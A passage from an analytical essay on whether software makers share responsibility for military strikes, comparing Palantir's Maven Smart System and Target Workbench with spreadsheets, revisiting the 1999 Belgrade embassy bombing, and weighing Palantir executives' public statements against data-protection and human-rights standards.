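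Staff next checked whether any protected building stood near these coordinates. Several databases, including the no-strike list, still had the embassy at its old address some four miles away. Cross-checking the databases did not help, because their compilers had copied the same outdated entry. The right address was in the Belgrade telephone book and in a 1997 American intelligence report, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so updating embassy addresses had a low priority. A similarly neglected entry preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

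No one at the three CIA meetings that reviewed the proposal asked how the officer had located the building. The package that went to the military therefore contained no warning that its coordinates were an estimate. Reviewers at the American headquarters in Europe compared them with a database into which government mapping analysts had put the same location, so they matched. Lindsay calls this circular reporting. Each check added a document to the file and made it look better supported, but every check depended on one officer's estimate.

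One intelligence officer, who had come across the proposal by chance, doubted it because he remembered seeing, years earlier, that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to tell them. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory, but he left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again and reached a different officer, who told him that the bomber was already on its way. The staff there say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. A B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs, which hit exactly where the crew had aimed them. They killed three journalists and injured twenty embassy staff.

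The military also prepared a PowerPoint slide for the target, and *Kill Chain* relates that it looked as well vetted as the slides for hundreds of targets that NATO struck without incident. Lindsay, who was a naval intelligence officer during that war, wrote in his journal that it was "an immense error, perfectly packaged". A standard slide makes a guess look like a surveyed position. The CIA could have included a line on the slide saying that the location had been worked out from house numbers, but it did not.

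Better software might not have prevented the bombing. A data-integration platform connected to the same databases would have worked faster and shown a better map, but it would still have placed the embassy four miles from its actual location. It would have helped if someone had also connected it to the list of diplomatic addresses or the 1997 report, or if it had brought up whatever the doubting officer had once read. Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, attributes the bombing to uncoordinated ways of handling information, which a new program does not necessarily change.

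### Who answered for the error

Tenet told Congress that he bore "ultimate responsibility" for the part intelligence had played, and that he was reviewing individuals' conduct. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Hamre (1999) promised that the Pentagon would change its targeting procedures. Pickering cleared the aircrew, who could not have recognised the building at night from that height. China wanted severe punishment for those responsible. The two official accounts attribute the bombing to the method, the databases and the reviews, not to a software company or the publishers of the commercial maps. People did criticise the 1997 map, but Tenet thought they made too much of it, because a city map is out of date the day after it appears.

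It seems right not to blame the toolmakers, for the same reasons that cleared the spreadsheet vendor. In Anbar, the staff themselves adapted the software, turning slides into a database and building their own tracker. Slides encourage people to leave out their doubts about next year's sales as well as about targets, so the objection that the company could have known of this effect is not specific to military use.

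The table rated the spreadsheet vendor's contribution as small, but in Anbar it was larger. A suspect's name appeared in Office files from the first report to the picture of his capture, and the format of those files affected what commanders could see. Microsoft would have a good deal to answer for if contribution alone determined responsibility. But Microsoft neither designed nor adapted Office for targeting and did not know about its use in any particular raid, so even a large contribution is poor evidence of complicity.

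### Palantir in Afghanistan

In 2011 Cukor helped American forces in Afghanistan start using Palantir's platform. He told Manson that it was "immediately a hit", and Kraus reports that it had 250 users within eight weeks. Among other things, the forces used it to study the Taliban's homemade bombs by combining records as different as fingerprints and weather patterns.

An Excel file could hold any one of these records, but somebody had to open two files to notice a connection between them. Palantir says in its summary that the product can search a laptop in the field, a headquarters database and another agency's files for anything about a known person, vehicle or telephone. The New Republic quotes an American on a sixth combat deployment as saying that three hours with the software had provided ten times more information than before. It showed insurgents moving from south-west to north-east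 across Panjwai district, and linked an attack to four earlier failed attempts with the same type of device. In late November 2011 the 82nd Airborne Division's intelligence chief in southern Afghanistan requested the software.

By combining records on the platform, users could also learn about US forces' own operations. They discovered that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. The staff in Anbar would have struggled to find this out, since their tracker did not link raids to targets. This counts in Palantir's favour, because a commander who knows about the earlier raids has a reason to question the purpose of another, although the same search could also supply names for more raids.

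Most of the praise for Palantir's software comes from its users and the company. In 2013, government auditors gave it some official support, reporting that the Marines and the special forces command had adopted it after finding it "easy to use" and "effective" in Afghanistan. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) adds that the Army, which had its own system, was trying to play down how well Palantir's worked.

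In its summary, Palantir says that analysts and operators from the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had helped to design the product "from the outset". The company evidently meant this as a recommendation, but it also suggests that the product, unlike Microsoft's, was made for their work. The artillery officer's remark about Office is therefore a weak defence of Palantir, although this does not make the company to blame for any particular raid, and finding bomb-makers saved lives. Microsoft can disclaim those deaths because it had not built its programs for targeting, but Palantir would need some other reason. The difference grew after Google chose not to renew its contract with Project Maven. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor then telephoned Palantir with an idea for a map on which a user could click a white dot, take its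 coordinates and target it.

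## Palantir's Maven Smart System compared with a spreadsheet

The map that Cukor described to Palantir grew into the Maven Smart System (MSS). From 2018 he worked on it with a few organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and Kraus reports that Palantir's prototype largely won out. By March 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region such as the Middle East) was using MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

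*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes MSS as government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software. Excel is also commercial software, but an army can keep a target list in it without Microsoft staff operating it.

In a talk reported by the online magazine Pirate Wires, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, explained why the military wanted such a platform. Maven's early algorithms could recognise cars and people well enough, he said, but this did little good because staff were still making decisions with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, and the detections had no place in that process. "The real issue is workflow," he concluded. Palantir's main contribution was therefore a way to pass a target from one person to the next. Staff had been using Office for this, so the comparison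 with a spreadsheet is a reasonable place to start.

### From a detection to a strike

Suppose the flatbed truck with the long load under its tarpaulin drives through an area that MSS covers. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected the system to 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. A decision about the truck might draw on drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and written reports. No staff could look at all of this. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from Maxar's satellites.

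A computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) finds the truck in the drone video and draws a yellow box round it. When special forces first used Maven's models, more than half of the detections were wrong, although during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. The technology has improved since then. Officials often quote figures on its speed, but a current error rate would be more useful.

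An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS considers this quick and straightforward, but it can be too quick. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This might be good enough for counting trucks in a depot, but when somebody is about to bomb one, it adds an approval to the record without much scrutiny.

Stanley demonstrated the next steps in public in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives his commentary. With three mouse clicks he turned an object on the map into a detection and moved it into a workflow, where other staff could work on it. The program then proposed courses of action. According to CSIS, it can rank the aircraft and other weapons within reach, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one,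 the user can order the strike and watch the result through drones or other sensors on the same screen.

Stanley called it "revolutionary" to do all this in one system. A former senior defence official described the video as an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show everything MSS does, and complained that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. The video was a poor guide to how people make these decisions because, by DefenseScoop's account, the demonstration went from detection to strike without dwelling on the military lawyer, the rules of engagement or anyone who might be near the truck.

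### Target Workbench

Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a targeting workflow in more detail. The brochure does not mention Maven, so some features may differ in MSS. But both products run on Palantir's platform, and CSIS lists target management among MSS's baseline capabilities.

Palantir calls the main screen a "Kanban board-like interface". A Kanban board has a column for each stage of a job and a card for each item, and workers move the cards from left to right. The method began in Toyota's factories, and many software teams use it to track bugs. On Palantir's board the items are targets, and the stages run from identification through execution to battle damage assessment. Each customer can rename the columns to fit its own procedures.

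Users can attach photographs, documents and detections to a target's record. They can also link the target's location to a moving object, so the location in the truck's record would update as the truck moved. An activity log lists the changes people have made, such as moving the target to another column. The staff in Anbar, whose mission tracker was sparse, would have found this useful.

Users see only the stages that their role allows. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst would see the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". This protects secrets, but it may also prevent an analyst who doubted a target from learning what happened to it. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 found out too late even without such restrictions.

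The customer can set which approvals are needed before anyone acts on a target, if the target or context is sensitive. Palantir writes that the product supports the standard stages of targeting "while permitting for maximal allowed customization", and that users can change the targeting loop when their first assumptions prove wrong. An army needs some of this flexibility because wars are unpredictable, but it makes the approval step only as strict as the customer chooses. Palantir therefore has a good argument that responsibility lies with the customer, since an army that requires only one hurried signature for a strike in a town could have required a second signature and more careful review.

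Other features seem designed to prevent mistakes. The board can connect to a no-strike list, show how recent the intelligence is and warn users as it goes out of date. The consultant's template had no such warning. If the truck's record had warned that nobody had checked the shed for years, the staff might have looked again. Connecting to a no-strike list helps only if the list is up to date, and the list was out of date in the Belgrade case.

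Target Workbench also connects to "Effector Pairing" programs, which match each target with an effector, meaning whatever acts on the target, usually a missile, a gun or an aircraft. The application can export messages in several formats to systems at the front. In Palantir's example workflow, the user orders satellite images, nominates targets from them, manages the targets on the board, plans the attack on a map and then orders more images to assess the damage.

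About half of the brochure would still make sense if "target" were replaced with "patient" or "invoice". Hospitals and accounts departments also need columns, permissions and a record of who changed what, but they don't need effector pairing.

### What a user could build in Excel

The table compares the functions of MSS and Target Workbench with those of an ordinary spreadsheet. Its middle rows list functions that a competent user could add to a spreadsheet without the vendor's help.

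| Kind of function | Task | In a spreadsheet | In MSS or Target Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | List, sort and group targets | Built in | Built in |
| Shared | Work on the same list at the same time | Built in | Built in |
| Shared | Limit who can see or change entries | By file or sheet | By role, classification and stage |
| User could build | Move a target through stages | A status column | A board with approvals |
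| User could build | Flag old intelligence | A date column and a formula | Automatic warnings |
| User could build | Check a no-strike list | A lookup in a pasted copy | A connection to the list |
| User could build | Rank aircraft by distance and fuel | A formula, with figures typed in | A recommendation from connected data |
| Made for targeting | Turn an object in drone video into a target | None | A few clicks |
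| Made for targeting | Match a weapon to the target and order the strike | None | On the same screen |
| Made for targeting | Send the target to an aircraft's systems | None | A message in a military format |

An officer could do more with Excel than the table shows, because Excel includes a programming language. But the more the officer programs, the less of the result is Microsoft's work. A spreadsheet could in principle do what MSS does, but only if somebody built another targeting system on top of it, and that person would then bear some responsibility for that system.

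The same reasoning applies to the middle rows. In a spreadsheet, the user decides when intelligence counts as old and how to weigh distance against fuel. In a finished product, the vendor has made at least the first version of these choices. Suppose the software sorts aircraft by time to strike, and lists one with a large bomb above one that has a small bomb and is four minutes further away. A busy officer will often take the first aircraft on the list, so more people near the truck may die. The officer is responsible for not choosing the second aircraft, but somebody at the company, or in the military office that specified the software, chose the sort order.

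The functions in the bottom rows pass Miller's test, so preparing strikes is part of what the product is for.

A table of separate functions also leaves out the connections between them. Staff who use Excel have to copy the truck's coordinates into the next program, and sometimes they make mistakes. MSS removes that source of error. But copying also gives several people a reason to look at the truck again, so a system that moves the target along automatically has to include some other chance for people to question it.

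### Which layer the comparison fits

The best argument for the comparison is that much of the software under MSS is not specific to war. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar described Palantir's products as layers. Apollo, the bottom layer, installs and maintains the rest. Foundry, the next layer, joins an organisation's data and lets people act on it. Gotham, the product for defence and intelligence agencies, sits on top of Foundry.

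Palantir first developed Foundry for commercial customers. Sankar's examples of its users are a worker in a Detroit car factory, another on an offshore oil platform and someone who runs hospital operations. Ted Mabrey, who heads the company's commercial business, said in the same interview that these customers have a lot in common with soldiers. An oil company wants to link a well's readings to everything else it knows about the well, and to receive an alert if sand threatens to get in. Software that does this does not have to differ much from software that links a radar track to a vehicle. Mabrey also mentioned the Excel macros that people write to make up for disconnected systems, so at this layer Palantir itself treats its product as a replacement for the spreadsheet.

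Many people also use MSS for work that has little to do with targets. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. Vincent lists troop records, logistics and supplies among the data that MSS brings together. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A Marine who files a routine report in Maven is using it as office software, and Palantir is no more responsible for that use than Microsoft would be.

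The spreadsheet comparison fits Foundry and some uses of MSS quite well. It fits Gotham badly, because Sankar himself called Gotham an operating system for defence intelligence organisations, and it fits the targeting functions worst.

Palantir did not design everything in MSS. The government produces some of the computer-vision models, other companies can develop applications on the platform, and Stanley says that soldiers rework the process once they have the software. But Palantir's product also changes to suit the customer. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes Pentagon budget documents that include money for engineers to connect new data sources and "digitize workflows". Spreadsheet vendors do not normally send engineers to rebuild the way a customer works.

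### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Officials recommend MSS mainly for its speed. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first used it in late 2020 in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. In the exercises of 2023 and 2024, the corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS quotes an assessment that many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

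If the comparison is fair, each person in the new cell did the work of a hundred, but the real saving may be smaller. An exercise involves no enemy fire, and the twenty people in the cell relied on others elsewhere who had trained the models and connected the data. "Performance" seems to mean speed and volume, so the result does not show that twenty people with MSS identify targets as accurately as two thousand did without it.

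The corps's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divided the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour and have 72 seconds for each one, assuming they worked without a break and didn't check each other's decisions. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. Some targets are much easier to judge than others, and a decision can be a refusal, so 1,000 decisions would not mean 1,000 strikes. Even so, 72 seconds is not long enough to watch the video, read the reports and consider whether the long object might be drainpipes.

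This was a goal, and the figures from actual wars are far lower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets for the Ukrainians. It called them "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was fighting. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. That maximum averages about one every five and a half minutes over 24 hours, and the Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire.

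On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people were working at once and planners had probably prepared a large share of the targets before the war, as forces usually do for an opening attack. Nobody outside the military knows how long the checks took.

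The pace then fell. Officials told reporters that American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to Terrill. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The pace of strikes depends on aircraft, crews and bombs as well as software, and Stanley wondered whether American supply chains could sustain such a war for months. These figures count the targets struck, but not how many of them were correctly identified or how many civilians died.

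Speed can protect civilians too. A crew that gets accurate coordinates in time may be able to hit a launcher before it drives into a town. A targeting cell that saves an hour assembling data can spend part of that hour checking the target, but only if the commander doesn't use all of it to strike more targets. Evidence from the Iran war suggests that commanders have used at least a good part of the time saved to strike more targets.

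### What language models add

MSS also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which Palantir supplies through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS uses unpublished company documents to describe several of the tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on a language model without writing code. Anthropic's Claude has been the model behind these tools, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has put its place there in doubt.

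Sources disagree about how much the models matter for targeting. Kevin Baker, whose essay traces the kill chain back to the Second World War, calls them marginal. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the government's mapping agency, told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, together they would make targeting fifty times faster.

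The dates support Baker's account. The corps was passing targets to Ukraine in 2022 and matched the 2003 cell in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but Palantir did not announce its partnership with Anthropic until November 2024. A language model is also not needed to find the truck in a video, rank the aircraft or send coordinates to one of them.

The official may still be right about the reading that comes before a nomination. American officials say staff use MSS to process about six million pages of text a day, far more than analysts could read. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the mapping agency, told Manson that language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. If reading reports was the slowest step, using a model to read them could make the whole process several times faster. But we can't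 put much confidence in "fivefold" without knowing which steps the official timed or whether the analysts checked the model's answers.

The model's influence also depends on what staff ask it to do. A summary of forty reports can leave out the one that mentions drainpipes, but an analyst can go back and read them. A proposed course of action has more influence on the result, since the officer may consider only the options on the screen. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration of planned features in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several courses of action and used the same interface to carry the plan forward.

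Language models are among the most general-purpose components in MSS, since people also use them for essays and recipes. If they are marginal, as Baker believes, most of the gain in speed must have come from the parts trained or built for military work, which weakens the comparison with a spreadsheet.

### How far the steps can be automated

In the process described so far, someone still approves each strike, but the steps around that approval can run with very little human work. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Janes understands from them that parts of the platform behind MSS can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

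A Palantir representative, speaking of an automated strike "that works", gave the example of a message sent over Link 16, a radio network that NATO forces use to exchange data. The platform sends the message to the aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot can refuse, but everything the pilot knows about the target may have come through the same system. A pilot who can see the target directly is much better placed to decide whether to refuse than one who sees only a symbol.

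Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". The military does make the final choice, within the law, about how far to automate targeting. But Palantir decides which options to offer, and a customer can't automate a step unless somebody has built the software for it. A company that offers a setting for fast approval has some responsibility for testing how well people judge targets at that speed.

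General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and added that "all this stuff will become automated". His opinion carries some weight because he had used the system in a war and had no reason to exaggerate its danger, but it does not settle how the law should classify MSS. Under the ICRC's definition, MSS is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each target. In its targeting role, though, it has more in common with a tank's fire-control computer than with a spreadsheet. That computer doesn't fire by itself either, and most people would regard it as part of the tank's armament.

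In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the former official who disliked Stanley's video also says that a platform that shows a commander the situation and one that commands forces are "two fundamentally different things". (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders.) The official thought it would be "a big deal" if the military began targeting directly from MSS, instead of using it to come up with targets for people to review. According to CSIS, users can already order a strike from the screen, so part of that change has happened. Palantir's term, "support tool", suits a platform that shows the situation better than one that commands forces.

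### Users, money and the programme's status

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and he connected the increase with the Iran war. Only some of these users work on targets. The Army wants to train newcomers faster, and *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, published by the U.S. Army, mentions plans for a standard eight-hour operator course. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practise recognising a bad recommendation.

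Allies have bought the software too. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026. In December, Poland gave Palantir a $300 million military contract, according to Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026).

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for MSS worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion. The budget programme that pays for MSS licences, engineering and cloud computing was to spend over $103 million in fiscal 2025 and over $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS.

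On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this is as permanent as a programme can get in the Pentagon. The former official warned that if MSS also became the main platform for command, it would "lock them in for a decade". Such a lock-in would weaken any later claim by Palantir that its contribution was small or easy to replace.

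It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In August an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make MSS a program of record and did not report that the change was complete.

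As of early December 2026, Congress had not approved the larger budget either, so the $1.5 billion was still a request. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that on 23 November Congress still had to settle spending for fiscal 2027. Smith (2026) explains in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that a stopgap law keeps most programmes at the previous year's level until 11 December.

The Pentagon would not say in November who was running the programme. It had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as director in the summer, but a source told Vincent that she no longer held the post. The office's redesigned website named only its two most senior officials. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". If the customer is responsible for how it uses the software, as Palantir maintains, the public needs to know which official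 is accountable for that use.

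## What Palantir says about killing and about its own responsibility

Palantir's executives have claimed a part in lethal operations when speaking to investors and customers. When critics or reporters question them, they say the customer decides how to use the software and is responsible for the result. Both kinds of statement are relevant to the comparison with spreadsheets, because a company's statements about its product's purpose are evidence of how it designed the product and what it knew.

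### Claims of a part in the fighting

At the end of Palantir's quarterly earnings call on 3 February 2025, a colleague invited Alex Karp, the chief executive, to address the many individual investors listening. Karp told them he was proud of the company's role, "especially in places we can't talk about". He said Palantir was there to make its partner institutions better than any others and, when necessary, "to scare enemies and on occasion, kill them", and that he hoped the investors were in favour of that.

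These words are in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Laleh Khalili also quotes them in the London Review of Books, and notes that anyone can watch the call on YouTube. MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025) has "our enemies", which doesn't change the meaning. Karp's grammar leaves it unclear whether Palantir or its partners do the killing. Since Palantir is a software company, it is more natural to read him as saying that its partners do, in which case he was claiming to have helped.

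Karp has been less consistent about Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview from 2026, mentions his earlier claim that Palantir was responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine", but gives no date or occasion for it. In the interview itself, he said only that "parts of that system are us", referring to Ukraine's targeting software, and that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. He had reason to be modest in front of his hosts. Neither statement includes a figure, and "parts of that system" could mean anything from a map to the core of the software.

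In March 2026, during the war against Iran, Karp spoke at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference, where hospitals and a rodeo organiser also presented projects. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* quotes him at length. He said that no operation had worked without software, "and we're in every single one of those fights". By "worked" he meant that it was lethal, that it decimated the enemy and that few innocent people died. He was "very, very proud" of helping American soldiers come home, which sometimes meant that people on the other side did not. Once a war had started, he said, the company was not interested in debating how it supported the soldiers. A reporter's quotations from a public stage are good evidence that Karp said this, but nobody outside the military could verify his claim about software, because that would require a list of the operations that worked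 and the software they used.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, used milder words on Bloomberg TV in the same month. According to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he predicted that people would look back on the Iran war as the first large combat operation really driven by AI. He also complained that "targeting" sounds to the public like shooting, when it is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". He is right that the process is bureaucratic, as the Joint Chiefs' lists and nominations show, but it does end with someone firing a weapon.

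On 10 June Karp told CNBC that Maven takes large language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to a transcript on CEOInterviews.AI, *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026). Later in the interview he said that the combination of infrastructure, Palantir's software and language models was lethal. Karp was partly making a sales argument against the companies that make the models. He wanted viewers to think that a model is of little use in a war until Palantir has connected it to an army's data.

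The June remark weakens the spreadsheet comparison more than the remark about killing enemies does. In Karp's account, the language model is the general-purpose component, like a spreadsheet, and Palantir supplies what makes it useful for killing. Karp is therefore claiming that Palantir adapts a general product for military use, which a spreadsheet maker can deny doing.

### Statements that leave responsibility with the customer

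In a 2020 blog post defending its approach to privacy, Palantir made its best-known disclaimer, which NYU Stern quotes: "We act as a data processor, not a data controller." The company explained that the organisations that license its software decide what can be done with their data. The passage that critics quote does not mention strikes.

Palantir took a similar position in May 2025 in replying to Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, who had written to the company about its work for Israel. Palantir's *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025) describes the software as a way for customers to use data they lawfully hold, and denies any part in Israel's Lavender database. According to a March 2026 news report republished by LexisNexis, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and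 approving targets.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, gave the fullest version of the company's position to the BBC in the spring of 2026. In the text republished by MyJoyOnline, he suggested thinking of Maven as "a support tool" that lets staff combine information they would otherwise go through piece by piece. The BBC asked what would happen if commanders short of time told their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley answered that this was a question for the military customers. He said they decide who makes which decision and that this is "not our role."

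Former employees also use the comparison with office software, but to answer the fear that Palantir would take British patients' records for itself. *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (Prospect, 2025) reports that several of them said few people worry about Bill Gates stealing their spreadsheet data. The comparison is reasonable as an answer to that fear, since Palantir has no rights to the data under its health service contract. The comparison does not show that Palantir resembles Microsoft in its responsibility for what customers do, and the article objects that Microsoft, unlike Palantir, rarely places engineers with its customers.

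### Processors and controllers in data law

"Processor" and "controller" are terms from European data-protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A controller decides why and how to process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. If a clinic hires a payroll company, the clinic is the controller of its nurses' salary records and the payroll company is a processor. One company can have both roles. In its *Privacy Statement*, Palantir calls itself a controller of the personal data it uses for its own business and "solely" a processor of its customers' data.

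The distinction is useful because a nurse who wants a mistake corrected knows to go to the clinic, and the payroll company can't start selling her details to advertisers without becoming a controller itself. The GDPR also requires processors themselves to keep the data secure and to warn the controller if an instruction seems to break data-protection law.

Data protection law can't settle who is responsible for a strike. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and the United States has no general law like it. Much of what a targeting staff uses, such as the coordinates of a shed or the fuel in an aircraft, isn't personal data. More importantly, the law assigns duties for handling information, whereas complicity concerns the wrongs that people commit with the help of that information. A firm that fills a spreadsheet with journalists' addresses for a gang of murderers could follow the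 gang's written instructions, encrypt the file and delete it on request, as a careful data processor should, and it would still have helped to kill the journalists.

Data law also lets a processor make some of the choices that matter most in targeting. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, the controller must decide the essential points, such as whose data to process and for how long. It may leave practical matters, including the choice of software, to the processor. In a targeting platform, these could include the order in which aircraft are listed and how the screen shows a doubtful match. Palantir may therefore have made decisions that affect who dies even if it is only a processor, as it says.

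### Whether the statements conflict

Taken literally, most of what Karp and Mosley have said is compatible. A rifle maker can be proud that an army won with its rifles and still leave the army to decide whom to shoot. Karp did not say in these remarks that Palantir chooses the targets, and Mosley did not deny that Maven helps to kill people. Mosley told the BBC that platforms like Maven had been "instrumental" to the American management of the Iran war, but insisted that responsibility must remain with the military. The Week's *Palantir* similarly quotes the aim of helping to "bring violence and death to our enemies" and reports Karp's view that the company can't dictate how customers use its tools.

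The boasts may also be exaggerated. Khalili calls Karp "a consummate salesman", and MPR News considers the remark about killing unusual as a company's pitch but typical of his brash style. American courts generally treat vague boasts to investors as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on, so he had little legal reason to be careful. His statements are weak evidence of how much Palantir contributed to any war, and no evidence that its software mattered in a particular strike.

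These claims are better evidence of purpose. A company that exaggerates how well its product helps to kill still means the product to help, and can hardly claim to be surprised when a customer uses it that way. Palantir has also stated this purpose in a letter that was not meant to excite shareholders. Courtney Bowman, its global director of privacy and civil liberties, wrote the letter in April 2025 to answer accusations about Gaza. She sent it to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organisation that tracks companies' conduct. In it, Palantir (2025) called improving the American military's ability to fight and win wars "a moral good".

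That is a respectable belief, and holding it doesn't amount to sharing in a wrong. Lepora and Goodin's formula adds blame when a contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Karp's declared purpose is to defeat enemies with little loss of innocent life, so the formula would add no blame on that ground for an unlawful strike he did not want. Kutz is less forgiving because he looks for an intention to take part in a joint project. "We're in every single one of those fights" expresses that intention about as clearly as a supplier can, and on Kutz's view a participant is accountable even if its own contribution made no difference.

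Palantir's statements about its own responsibility conflict more seriously. In 2023, after the company showed a language model helping to plan an attack, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked about its human rights checks. *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*, the reply published by the Centre, repeats a passage from Palantir's blog. In it, the company wrote that providers of technology for lethal and non-lethal force "bear a responsibility to understand and confront the relevant ethical concerns" about how people apply their products, and that this responsibility grows "the deeper technology becomes embedded" in the most consequential decisions. In the letter of April 2025, Bowman goes further and accepts that Palantir must build its workflows with the customer's obligations under the law of war in mind.

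This is hard to reconcile with "That's not our role". Mosley is right that a vendor can't decide which officer may approve a strike. But Palantir's design affects how likely officers are to approve a recommendation without checking it. By the standard in its own blog, the company should therefore have an answer to the BBC's question, based, for example, on tests of how often officers accept a wrong recommendation under pressure.

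Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify that targets aren't civilian. Mosley rejected the suggestion that Maven rushes anyone, but he said commanders now act faster as a "consequence of the increased efficiency" it has made possible.

He was also careful to describe having a human in the loop as "the current set-up". A customer could choose a different one, and Rozouvan has reported that Palantir's platform can already automate much of the path from sensor to weapon around a single approval. The Pentagon, to which Palantir had assigned responsibility, cited operational security and would not tell the BBC who would be held responsible if something went wrong.

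### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a more detailed standard. They are formally non-binding, as Talking Rights (2025), a blog based at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, points out. But Palantir says in its *Human Rights Policy* that it supports them, and it acknowledges a responsibility "to endeavor to protect human rights".

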